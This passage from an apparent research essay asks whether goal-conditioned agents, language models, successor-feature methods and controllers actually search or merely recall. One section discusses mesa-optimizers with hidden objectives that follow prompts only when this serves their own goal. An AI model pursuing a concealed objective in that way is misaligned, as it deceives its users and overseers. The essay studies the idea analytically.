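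With relabelling, the learning algorithm DQN easily solved strings of up to 50 bits, compared with only 13 bits without it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and hold it at a target position, with that position given to the policy as an input. The trained policies worked on a physical arm without further training, so they coped with at least the small differences between the simulator and the real robot.

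### What scores on familiar goals leave open

After enough relabelled attempts, a network may output the right move for all 600 combinations of cell and goal. If someone then changes the goal halfway along a route, the policy immediately switches to moves toward the new goal, but so does the table, which only recalls stored moves. Even a small network can store that many moves. If it has two hidden layers of 256 units, the weights between those layers alone take up 131 kilobytes at 16 bits each, nearly 900 times as much as the table. So a network with a perfect score on the training goals could be using recall, planning, or any mixture of the two.

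Sometimes there are too many goals for a policy to memorize what to do for each one. Strings of 50 bits give $2^{50}$ goals, about a quadrillion, and $2^{100}$ pairs of state and goal. No agent could practise more than a tiny fraction of these pairs, and no network could store them all. But the rule "flip any bit that differs from the goal" covers every pair. A network that has learned this rule reaches every goal in the fewest possible steps, so its retargetability $R$ is 1 over a quadrillion goals. It doesn't compare plans, or even predict what a flip will do. Such a policy is far smaller than a lookup table but still doesn't search, which is the intermediate case that the argument from compactness left open.

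The rule works because changing one bit doesn't affect the others. On the grid, the similar rule "move towards the goal" fails when a partition blocks the direct route. A test for planning therefore needs a task that no such shortcut can solve, and combinations of state and goal that the agent hasn't practised.

### Pairs the agent has never practised

In reinforcement learning, "stitching" means combining parts of separate attempts in order to solve a task that no single attempt covered. If an agent has gone from A to B in one attempt and from B to C in another, the test is whether it can get from A to C.

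Researchers usually expect this to depend on how the agent learns its values. Temporal-difference methods, such as DQN, update the value of one state from the estimated value of the next, as in the grid example above. The value of reaching C can therefore pass back through B to A, even if no single attempt went from A to C. Monte Carlo methods learn only from what happened in the rest of an attempt, so they have no explicit way to connect A to C in that case.

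Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this with an agent that carries boxes around an open grid. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a box and put one down. Its goal input is a picture of the grid with the boxes in their desired places. In the first experiment, they divided a 6 × 6 grid into quarters. During training, all the boxes started in one quarter and had to go to an adjacent one. In the test, the boxes had to go to the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent had seen the starting and goal arrangements during training, but never paired with each other. Each method trained on 500 million recorded steps.

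With one box, DQN scored almost perfectly on both the training task and the diagonal test. Two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive RL and C-learning, did much worse on the diagonal test than in training. DQN's test score fell as the number of boxes grew, reaching 0% with four boxes.

DQN's success with one box shows that the agent does more than repeat journeys it has practised, but not that it joins the two halves of the journey at run time. Temporal-difference learning joins them during training, and the finished policy may only retrieve the result. DQN also trained on relabelled goals, half of which were random states, so its updates may well have covered diagonal pairs even though no episode set one as the task. If so, its success is closer to precomputed search.

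The failure with four boxes is more informative. For a search program that had the game's rules, the diagonal task would be longer than the adjacent one but not different in kind, since picking up a box works the same way everywhere. DQN evidently hadn't learned such a program, though it might still have learned a search whose world model fails in unfamiliar situations. Four boxes can be placed on a 6 × 6 grid in 58,905 ways, and a typical mistake was to carry one box towards the far quarter too early, which spread the boxes out in a way that never occurred in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that a test like this doesn't separate the ability to combine familiar pieces from the ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

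Their second experiment avoids the problem. On a 5 × 5 grid with three boxes, every training episode started with one box already on its target, so the agent only had to move two. In the test it had to move all three, but it could do so without passing through any unfamiliar arrangement. Four of the five methods, including two Monte Carlo methods, did nearly as well on the test as in training. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which probably explored too little. Contrastive RL also did well with four boxes after training on three. Enlarging the network narrowed the remaining gap considerably, and mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of learning.

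This result contradicts the expectation that Monte Carlo methods can't stitch, but it is weak evidence for search. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the stitching happens in the network's internal representations. A simple routine would also be enough: find a box that is not on a target, carry it to a free target, and repeat. It works for any number of boxes without comparing plans. The experiments used only a simple grid and a few algorithms, so results might differ on more complex tasks.

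Other recent work also leaves it unclear whether goal-conditioned policies search. In goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, a policy learns to imitate recorded actions instead of learning values, and it can do well on its training tasks without generalising to new pairs of state and goal. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this failure to how the network represents states. Training the network to give similar representations to states that occur close together in time improved its performance, but this training adds no step that compares plans. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) made goal-conditioned networks much deeper, up to 1,024 layers, and the agents became 2 to 50 times better at reaching their goals. Deeper networks can do more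 steps of calculation before each action, which could allow more search, but they can also learn better rules, and the scores don't show which of these caused the improvement.

### Pointing a language model at a goal

A language model is the broadest goal-conditioned policy in use today. Its state is the text so far, its actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) it can write next, and its goal is the task the prompt specifies. A user can replace a request for a recipe with a request for a proof without changing the model's weights. A prompt that spells out every step of the proof would be too large an edit to count as retargeting, but short prompts can specify an enormous range of tasks, and the model is competent at many of them.

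Thane Ruthenis argued in 2024 that OpenAI's o-series models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, already amount to a retargetable search. In this view, the models would use their extra computing time to generate candidate solutions and discard the bad ones, judged by the target in the prompt or by an external checker such as a theorem prover. Anyone could then retarget the search by changing one compact element, either the target or the checker.

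Rohin Shah, who had doubted John Wentworth's search assumption in 2022, agreed that near-future systems would be easy to retarget in this way, and pointed out that the same was true of any chatbot. But he saw a large difference between a model that does better when it thinks longer and a mesa-optimizer with an explicitly represented goal that someone could overwrite. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have such a goal, and was unsure about superintelligence. He added that if changing the prompt kept working all the way up to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem.

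Shah is right to keep the two apart. Wentworth's plan was meant for mesa-optimizers, and a mesa-optimizer could follow prompts as long as this served its own objective. A new prompt would change its task but not its objective. Shah's reply doesn't refute Ruthenis's narrower claim, though. If a model generates and compares solutions to whatever problem the prompt sets, it is searching, and the prompt retargets that search.

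We can't tell whether a model uses search just from knowing that it accepts goals. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and then for the capital of Chile, the model can answer both by recall. The user might then give it a scheduling problem, which it solves by trying several timetables. The interface is the same in both cases, so we have to look at how the model reaches its answers.

### Search written out as text

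A model can search by writing down candidates and reacting to what it has written, or it can search within a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers and produces one token.

Search is easy to recognise when a model writes out its steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes and backs up at dead ends. The prompt lists the one-way connections between points, followed by a target and a starting point. Suppose the connections are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, the start is A and the target is E. The model might write B, D, B, A, C, E, which shows it failing through B and then succeeding through C. If the target is D instead, it can stop after B, D.

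This meets the process definition about as well as breadth-first search on the grid does, and for the same reasons. Replacing one token in the prompt gives the model a new goal. Each forward pass only has to find an unvisited neighbour or return to the previous point, so the search happens across the loop in which the network writes text and reads it back.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out this procedure on any directed graph, including graphs with cycles. With one layer, the required size (the product of the number of attention heads, the width and the numerical precision) grows with the square of the number of points, but with two layers it grows only slightly faster than the number of points. They also prove that training can find the two-layer solution and that it works on unseen graphs. The training examples have to be carefully chosen traces of depth-first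 search, which the model learns to imitate.

There is also evidence that ordinary language models use their written steps to reach the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes attempts to read the final answer from a model's internal activity while it was still reasoning. On tasks that need explicit multi-step reasoning, the exact answer emerged only one step before the reasoning ended. In a parity task, for example, it appeared after the model had counted all the digits. Some other tasks gave an early hint of the answer, but relying on the hint was less accurate than asking the model to answer directly, without reasoning. If the models had finished the search before writing the steps, the answer should have been readable much earlier.

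### Search within one forward pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests how far ahead models can plan without writing anything down. It uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a centre. The prompt describes the graph and gives a target, which is the point at the end of one branch, and the model has to answer with the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model can only beat guessing by tracing the path between the target and the centre. The number of points on a branch is the planning depth.

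They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and told it only whether its final answer was right. A model counted as reaching a depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches:

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
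| GPT-5.4, reasoning turned off | examples in the prompt | 7 |

Outsiders can't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so 7 may understate what it could learn, and newer models may do better. Still, the progress is slight given that the small transformer has only 1.6 million weights. When the models could write out their steps, they solved graphs of depth 20 after 20 training updates.

The main obstacle seems to be finding the method rather than carrying it out. Models trained on graphs of depth 5 could solve some of depth 8, but models trained only on depth 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues use this to reconcile two earlier results. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024 that transformers fail completely on this task, while Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers in 2025 to look at least 15 steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues mixed shallow and deep problems, so a network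 could learn a short look-ahead first and then extend it. When all the graphs have the same depth, a network has to get every step right before it receives any useful signal.

Even solving a star graph is not quite search under the process definition. The model cannot recall the answer to a new graph, but it can start from the target and follow the connections backwards. Because the branches meet only at the centre, this takes several steps of inference but never requires a choice between alternatives. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it works this way.

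*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a still weaker definition of planning, in which a model plans if it internally represents a later word and this representation causes it to write the word. In one test, the model must choose the right article in "Someone who handles financial records is a/an", which requires anticipating "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion weights succeeded consistently. This shows that larger models choose words to fit ones they have not yet written, but a model could arrive at "accountant" by association, without evaluating any other word.

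A transformer's layers could in principle do much more. Ma and Sojoudi also construct networks that look ahead inside the layers while they choose the next step of a written search. If the network has stored which points lie within a certain distance of each point, one more layer can combine these records and double the distance. A network with $k$ layers, for $k\ge3$, can therefore look

$$1+2^{k-3}$$

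steps ahead. For eight layers this is 33 steps, against the 3 that Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer learned. The two tasks differ, and the constructed network has hand-picked weights and a width that grows with the graph. But the gap suggests that what a network can look ahead to in one pass depends at least as much on how people train it as on how many layers it has.

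## Stored predictions that work for any reward

A universal value function takes the goal as an input, so the network has to learn how values differ between goals. With the successor representation, the agent instead stores predictions of which states it will visit after each move. These predictions don't include the goal, so the agent can calculate what the visits are worth once it has one. The goal can be any reward function, which assigns each state a number for how good or bad it is, so it can express much more than "reach this cell".

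Dayan (1993) proposed the idea in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, arguing that a learning algorithm should treat states as similar to the extent that the same states tend to follow them. Closeness on a map can be misleading, because an agent may need many moves to get between two cells on either side of a wall, and the values of those cells can be very different.

### Taking the reward out of the prediction

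Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy. Let $T$ be the matrix of probabilities that it moves from one state to another in a single step, and let $r$ list the reward for being in each state. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less. The values of the states are then

$$V=r+\gamma Tr+\gamma^2T^2r+\dots=(I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots)\,r=Mr.$$

Each row of $M$ gives the expected number of visits to every state from one starting state, with later visits discounted. The rewards appear only in $r$. As *Reward Bases* points out, an agent that has stored $M$ can recompute the correct values immediately after any change to the rewards.

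On the 5 × 5 grid, $M$ has 625 entries for one policy. It also contains a limited world model. Since $M=(I-\gamma T)^{-1}$, inverting $M$ recovers the one-step transition probabilities under that policy. The agent doesn't need to invert $M$, because it only multiplies $M$ by the rewards.

A list with a reward for every state is impractical in a large environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a short list of features $\phi$ instead, such as whether the agent has just picked up food or water. The reward is $\phi\cdot w$, where the weights $w$ give the current worth of each feature. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$ is

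$$\begin{aligned}Q^\pi(s,a)&=\mathbb E^\pi[\phi_1\cdot w+\gamma\,\phi_2\cdot w+\gamma^2\phi_3\cdot w+\dots]\\&=\mathbb E^\pi[\phi_1+\gamma\,\phi_2+\gamma^2\phi_3+\dots]\cdot w\\&=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.\end{aligned}$$

The weights come out of the expectation because they are constant. The remaining factor, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted total of each feature. Barreto and colleagues call these totals successor features. An agent can learn them by temporal-difference learning, with features in place of rewards. The prediction for one step is the feature observed there plus $\gamma$ times the prediction for the next.

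The weights can take any real values, so they specify a continuum of goals. Barreto and colleagues mention an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty, and a producer whose goods change in price while the production line stays the same. In both cases, changing a few weights changes the goal, and the weights contain no route or plan. The goals also use the same stored predictions, unlike those in the grid's 600-entry table.

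### Two corridors

An agent stands at a junction between two corridors. The left one leads to room X and the right one to room Y. The agent can't turn back, and it reaches either room on its third move. X is worth 10 and Y is worth 1. The two features record arrival at X and arrival at Y. The discount is 0.9, so a reward on the third move counts for $0.9^2=0.81$ of its full size.

| | Left | Right |
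|---|---|---|
| Stored prediction $\psi$ (X, Y) | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| Value if X = 10 and Y = 1 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| Value if X = 1 and Y = 10 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| Correct $\psi$ if the corridors swap ends | (0, 0.81) | (0.81, 0) |

The agent starts by going left. If someone swaps the rewards and tells the agent the new weights, it goes right on the next trip, without trying either corridor again or simulating a walk down either one.

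Suppose the rewards stay at 10 and 1 but someone rebuilds the corridors, so that the left one leads to Y and the right one to X. The stored prediction still gives "left" a value of 8.1, so the agent walks to the poor room. Even if each new observation completely replaces the old prediction, one trip corrects only the last cell of the corridor. The second trip corrects the cell before it, and the third corrects the junction. At that point "left" has the value 0.81, but so does "right", because the agent still predicts that the right corridor leads to Y. It has to try the right corridor to discover that X is there.

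A map of the rebuilt corridors would not help the agent, because its calculation has no input for one. Breadth-first search with the same map would go right on the first trip. So the agent can change goals as easily as a search program, but it has to relearn its predictions when the environment changes.

Like an agent with a universal value function, the agent searches only in a weak sense, because it compares single moves and relies entirely on stored predictions of their consequences.

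### Predictions that belong to one policy

Even when the environment stays the same, changing the weights does not always produce the right behaviour. The predictions in $\psi^\pi$ are for an agent that follows the policy $\pi$ after its first move, and a new goal may call for a different policy.

Suppose the left corridor ends in a fork, with X on one side and a third room, Z, on the other. Z was worthless during training, so the agent learned a policy of always turning towards X. Its prediction for "left" therefore contains 0.81 visits to X and none to Z. If X is now worth 0, Y is worth 1 and Z is worth 20, the stored predictions give "left" a value of 0 and "right" a value of 0.81, so the agent goes right and misses the reward of 20 in Z.

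If the agent started at the fork, it would turn the right way, because $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ covers every first action, including ones the policy would not take. The error occurs only when the unfamiliar choice lies further ahead. There are six ways to rank three rooms by reward, and the agent fails to reach the best room only when the order is Z, Y, X. Its retargetability $R$ over these six goals is therefore 5/6.

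Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store predictions for several policies. When a new goal arrives, the agent calculates what each action would be worth under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in the collection:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\max_i\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

They call this generalized policy improvement. If the agent in the corridor also has predictions for a policy that turns towards Z, "left" gets a value of 16.2 under that policy, and $R$ rises to 1. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact predictions, the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the collection. It can do better than all of them by following different policies in different places.

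A second theorem limits the agent's loss, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible policy. With exact predictions and features of length at most 1, the loss is no more than $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has an optimal policy. With a discount of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, the loss is at most 2. For the fork, the old weights (10, 1, 0) and the new ones (0, 1, 20) are about 22 apart, so the bound is nearly 450, although the agent could win at most 16.2. The guarantee is therefore informative only for goals close to familiar ones. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that no weighting of the features reproduces exactly.

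In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal region and could pick up three kinds of objects on the way. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. An agent using successor features with generalized policy improvement earned more than twice the average return of one that reused old policies without successor features, which in turn earned about twice as much as one using ordinary Q-learning. The agents kept learning during each task, so their scores reflect both quick retargeting and further learning.

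A second experiment is closer to pure retargeting. A simulated arm with two joints trained on 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance also improved on the other 8. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had supplied the measurements needed for those 8.

Generalized policy improvement is also closer to search than a single set of predictions is, because the agent compares whole policies against an objective at run time. Barreto and colleagues say that it corresponds "in some sense to planning at a higher level of temporal abstraction". That seems fair, but the agent can only choose from a fixed collection of policies. It evaluates each one by looking up a stored summary, and all of these summaries become wrong if the corridors swap ends.

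### One representation for every policy

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, try to remove the dependence on particular policies. They train two functions on an agent's experience without any rewards. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ describes the future after action $a$ in state $s$, and the backward function $B(s,a)$ describes how an agent gets to that state and action. The vector $z$ stands for a goal and also for the policy that pursues it. Once someone specifies a reward $r$, the agent calculates

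$$z=\mathbb E[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)],\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_aF(s,a,z)\cdot z,$$

where the average runs over the states and actions in the training data.

Training makes the product of $F$ and $B$ approximate how often the agent will later reach each state and action if it follows $\pi_z$, relative to how common they are in the data. Multiplying these predicted visits by their rewards and adding up the results gives $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$, which is therefore the value of $\pi_z$. The policy $\pi_z$ always picks the action with the highest value. A policy that picks the best action by its own values is optimal, so with perfect training $\pi_z$ is optimal for whatever reward produced $z$.

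The definition is circular, because $F$ must predict the behaviour of policies that are defined by $F$. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact solution exists in a finite environment if the vectors are long enough. For the grid, with 25 cells and 4 actions, slightly more than 100 numbers per vector are enough. Shorter vectors give an approximation.

In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, vectors of about 100 numbers were enough for a version of the game *Ms. Pac-Man* that the agent saw only as pixels. The goals were 148 positions on the screen. The best version of the method did about as well as a DQN agent trained specifically to reach goals using hindsight relabelling. To make the trained agent avoid forbidden places on its way to a target, Touati and Ollivier only had to subtract a multiple of each forbidden place's $B$ vector from the target's. They give individual examples of success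 on these avoidance tasks, but no success rates.

This method can't pursue every goal, because a short vector can't describe every reward. The agent treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. The method also tends to blur fine detail. In a maze, an agent using vectors of 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) replaces the circular definition with a simpler one. Its one-step variant learns predictions for only the policy that generated the training data, then uses them to derive a policy for each goal. This makes learning easier but brings back part of the old limitation. Suppose the data came from an agent that turned each way at the fork half of the time, and that X is now worth −10, Y is worth 1 and Z is worth 10. The stored value of "left" is the average for X and Z, which is 0, so the new policy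 goes right and gets 0.81, when it could have gone left to Z and got 8.1. One step of improvement never makes a policy worse if the predictions are exact, but it may not produce the best policy.

Touati and Ollivier say that an object like theirs would in a sense encode "the solutions of all possible planning problems in the environment". It would be a very compressed form of precomputed search. But no choice of $z$ can account for a wall that has moved, because $z$ changes only which reward the agent pursues in the environment it trained in.

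### Rats and devalued food

Psychologists have long changed animals' goals to find out how they choose their actions. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing has been rewarded before. Its behavior looks the same in either case as long as the food stays attractive.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) separated the two by making the food unattractive. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then injected some of the rats with lithium chloride to make them ill after eating the pellets, and these rats came to avoid the pellets. Other rats also received pellets and injections, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced pellets, so they could not learn during the test that it now led to something unpleasant.

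The rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less. No press had ever been followed by illness, so they could not have learned this from pressing and must have used some knowledge of what the lever produced. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. With longer training, rats often keep pressing for food they no longer want, which is called a habit.

In reinforcement learning, model-based agents plan with a model of what their actions lead to, while model-free agents store the values of actions from past experience. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe devaluation as the traditional gold standard for showing that an animal uses a model to predict the outcomes of its actions.

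But an agent with successor features would pass this test without planning. It would have stored the prediction that pressing leads to pellets, and illness would change the weight on pellets from positive to negative. The value of pressing would become negative as soon as the agent multiplied the two. Passing therefore shows that an animal doesn't rely only on stored action values, but it doesn't show whether the animal thinks ahead when it chooses.

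### Changing the rewards or changing the route

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues used a second kind of change to distinguish planning from stored prediction in people. Participants first learned two sequences of three states, which ended in different rewards. They then saw the sequences only from the second state onward. In one condition, the two rewards had been swapped. In the other, the rewards stayed with their final states, but each second state now led to the other sequence's final state. Participants then chose between the two starting states, which they had not visited since the change.

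Both changes reverse the correct choice, just as they do in the two corridors. The strategies make different predictions:

| Strategy | After the rewards swap | After the transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | old choice | old choice |
| Stored predictions of states | new choice | old choice |
| Planning with an updated model | new choice | new choice |

In two studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted their choices better when the rewards had changed than when the transitions had. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which uses the same two conditions, reports that researchers have traditionally treated both as measures of model-based learning. If that were right, people should do equally well in both. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people rely partly on stored predictions, which make their choices flexible in some respects and habitual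 in others.

A mixture of planning and stored predictions would also produce a difference of this kind, so it doesn't show that anyone relied on stored predictions alone. Planning alone could produce it too, if people find a change in the order of events harder to notice or remember than a change in reward, because a planner with an outdated model makes the same mistake as an agent with outdated predictions. The comparison is fair only if participants have learned both changes equally well.

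*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* says that much behavioural and neural evidence points to people and animals using a successor representation, but that nobody knows how they acquire it. How they acquire it affects what the transition test can show. A person who mentally rehearsed the new transitions during a pause could correct her stored predictions before the choice, and so pass the test without planning when she chooses.

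### Habits that follow the goal

Repeated changes of goal create another problem, which Akam, Costa and Dayan studied in simulations of the popular two-step task. On each trial the subject chooses action A or B. Action A usually leads to state $a$ and B to state $b$, but on 30 per cent of trials this is reversed. The chance of a reward in each state drifts over time.

The informative trials are those with a rare result. Suppose the subject chooses A, unexpectedly lands in $b$ and gets a reward. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions will choose A again. A planner will switch to B, because B usually leads to $b$. Researchers therefore take switching after such trials as a sign of planning.

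Planning hardly increases reward in the original task. In the simulations, the planner earned a reward on 55.7 per cent of trials and the simpler agent on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. Akam and colleagues also studied a simplified version in which the usual result occurs on 80 per cent of trials and each second state has only one action. The chance of reward is 80 per cent in one second state and 20 per cent in the other, and these chances swap over the course of the task. Here the planner earned a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials and the simpler agent on 59.4 per cent, so a subject has more reason to plan.

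It also has more reason to learn a good habit. One of Akam and colleagues' agents used where the last trial ended, and whether it was rewarded, as a cue. It learned to choose A after a reward in $a$ or a failure in $b$, and B after a reward in $b$ or a failure in $a$. These rules make it switch after a rare result as a planner would, but it never considers where A or B leads.

Researchers can distinguish this agent from a planner by looking at earlier trials, because its choices depend only on the previous trial, while a planner's depend on several. But another agent kept a running estimate of which state was currently more likely to give a reward, and used a fixed rule to choose an action from that estimate. Its choices looked very similar to the planner's, even over several trials, and it earned about as many rewards. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting models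 of both agents to the full record of choices.

Both habits are small goal-conditioned policies. The location of recent rewards indicates the current goal, and a fixed rule gives the action for it. After enough training, changing the goal again just selects another rule the agent already has. This works only because A keeps leading mostly to $a$. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* therefore uses a version of the task in which each action's usual and rare results sometimes swap. The best action after a reward in $a$ is then sometimes A and sometimes B, so no fixed rule from reward location to action keeps working. A planner can still use its current estimate of where each action leads.

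An agent can respond well to a new goal by combining it with stored knowledge about the environment, all of which is still correct. If the transitions change, part of that knowledge becomes wrong, and an agent that knows about the change but has had no chance to practise or rehearse has to work out the consequences when it chooses. Changing the transitions therefore separates planning from stored prediction better than changing the goal does, so a trained network that accepts new goals should also be tested with new walls.

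Changed transitions are no longer a useful test if the agent has become familiar with them. An agent that experiences enough reversals between the same two arrangements could learn one set of rules for each and use recent transitions to decide which set applies. Such an agent would be a small version of the grid table that has the walls in its index. The test therefore has to use an arrangement that the agent could not have prepared for.

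## Thermostats and equation solvers

A thermostat subtracts the room's temperature from the number on its dial and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. Turning the dial from 18 to 21 degrees gives it a new goal, which it reaches just as reliably if the heater is strong enough. The dial covers a continuum of goals and the device stores no entry for any of them, so the example doesn't depend on an impossibly large lookup table.

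The thermostat compares the room's temperature with the target and uses a fixed rule to turn the heater on or off based on the difference. It doesn't compare possible actions. To count as search under the process definition, it would have to predict the temperature with the heater on and with it off, then choose whichever came closer to 21. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* takes search to mean evaluating several candidates and returning the best, and uses the thermostat as its central counter-example.

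A thermostat can also correct for some changes in its surroundings. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the heater runs for longer. The thermostat doesn't have to detect the window, because each temperature reading already reflects the window's effect. Adjusting to a changed environment is therefore weak evidence of planning when simple feedback can correct for the change. Feedback doesn't help if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, since the same rule then makes a cold room colder.

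### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski divides optimizers into two groups. A selection process repeatedly constructs and evaluates options, and only its final output matters. A controller, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. It can't undo a decision, and each one affects what it can do next. An observer who judges the missile's path against alternatives is comparing it with paths the missile never took.

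Demski was responding to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimizer includes selection but excludes control. He doubts that this was obviously the right choice, because some controllers are powerful. For example, a guided missile might use a simple world model to track its target and a formula to steer, though Demski isn't sure that real missiles work this way. Such a missile would have a world model and an explicit objective without being a mesa-optimizer.

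Not all controllers are retargetable. A thermostat stores its target in one place, but Demski points out that a system with many sensors and actuators could regulate itself without any single part representing the target. He describes plants as very complex thermostats with no apparent target of this kind. It may be impossible to give such a system a new goal with a small edit.

### One gain for every set-point

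An ordinary thermostat is crude, but even an optimal controller can work without comparing possible actions. Linear-quadratic control deals with systems whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, and whose penalties grow with the square of the error and of the effort.

Suppose a pump can add water to a tank or remove it once a minute. If the level is $x$ and the pump changes it by $u$, the next level is $x+u$. The target level, or set-point, is $s$, and each minute costs $(x-s)^2+2u^2$. If the pump always closes a fraction $K$ of the gap, then $u=K(s-x)$, and $K$ is called the feedback gain. From a starting gap of $e$, the total cost over all future minutes is

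$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1+2K^2)(1-K)^{2t}e^2=\frac{1+2K^2}{2K-K^2}\,e^2.$$

Closing the whole gap at once ($K=1$) gives a penalty of $3e^2$, and closing a quarter of it each minute gives about $2.57e^2$. The best gain is ½, which closes half the gap each minute and gives a penalty of $2e^2$. Engineers usually calculate the gain from the Riccati equation, which also allows for plans that don't close a fixed fraction of the gap. For this tank, the equation also gives ½.

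The set-point has dropped out of the calculation, so the rule $u=\tfrac12(s-x)$ is optimal for every set-point. With a set-point of 60 cm, a tank at 20 cm fills to 40, 50 and then 55 cm. If someone changes the set-point to 30 cm when the level is at 50 cm, the next levels are 40, 35 and 32.5 cm. One new number changes an unlimited sequence of pump actions, so the edit can't contain the plan.

Finding the gain was an optimization, and an engineer who tried several values of $K$ and compared how well they performed was searching. But this happened before the controller ran, as it did with the grid's table. The result is a single number rather than an entry for every goal, and at run time the controller only subtracts and halves.

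The stored gain is correct for only one trade-off between error and effort. If the penalty on pumping rises from $2u^2$ to $6u^2$, the best gain falls to ⅓, and changing the set-point cannot change the stored gain to match. Replacing ½ with ⅓ is a small edit, but whoever makes it must first solve the new optimization problem, so even a small edit can contain the result of a search.

The same gain also works for some altered tanks. If the pump runs at half strength, the gap shrinks by a quarter each minute instead of half, and the level still approaches the target. If the tank leaks 2 cm a minute, the level settles 4 cm below the target. If the pump runs at more than four times its original strength, each correction overshoots the target by more than the previous gap, so the level swings further and further away.

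### Two ways to the bottom of a bowl

An equation solver fits the functional definition of search more directly than a controller does, because it takes in a problem and returns a complete answer. Vendrov's example is Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations. Willison (2002) describes the method in *Gauss Jordan Elimination*. It starts with a matrix of the equations' coefficients and right-hand sides, then rescales and combines rows until each unknown is isolated or the matrix shows there is no solution.

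Consider the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+2x_2^2-b_1x_1-b_2x_2.$$

The goal is to make $f$ as small as possible, and changing $b$ changes the goal. For any $b$ the graph is a bowl, whose lowest point is where both slopes are zero:

$$2x_1=b_1,\qquad 4x_2=b_2.$$

Elimination divides the first equation by 2 and the second by 4, which gives $(1,1)$ for $b=(2,4)$ and $(2,1)$ for $b=(4,4)$. If $f$ also contained the term $x_1x_2$, both unknowns would appear in each equation, and elimination would begin by subtracting half of the first equation from the second. Elimination never calculates a value of $f$ in either case.

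Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves downhill, by an amount proportional to the slope. With a step of 0.25, the updates are

$$x_1\leftarrow x_1-0.25(2x_1-b_1),\qquad x_2\leftarrow x_2-0.25(4x_2-b_2).$$

Starting from zero, it produces these points:

| | Point for $b=(2,4)$ | $f$ | Point for $b=(4,4)$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Step 1 | (0.5, 1) | −2.75 | (1, 1) | −5 |
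| Step 2 | (0.75, 1) | −2.938 | (1.5, 1) | −5.75 |
| Step 3 | (0.875, 1) | −2.984 | (1.75, 1) | −5.938 |
| Elimination | (1, 1) | −3 | (2, 1) | −6 |

After 20 steps, gradient descent is within two millionths of the exact answer in both cases, and it approaches the same answer as elimination for every other $b$. The same edit retargets both programs and leaves both competent, but only gradient descent reaches the answer through successive candidates.

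Even so, gradient descent looks a lot like the tank's controller here. Its first update moves $x_1$ half of the remaining distance to $b_1/2$, just as the controller moves the water level halfway to the set-point. But the tank physically passes through levels of 40 and 50 cm, while 0.5 and 0.75 are only numbers in the program's memory.

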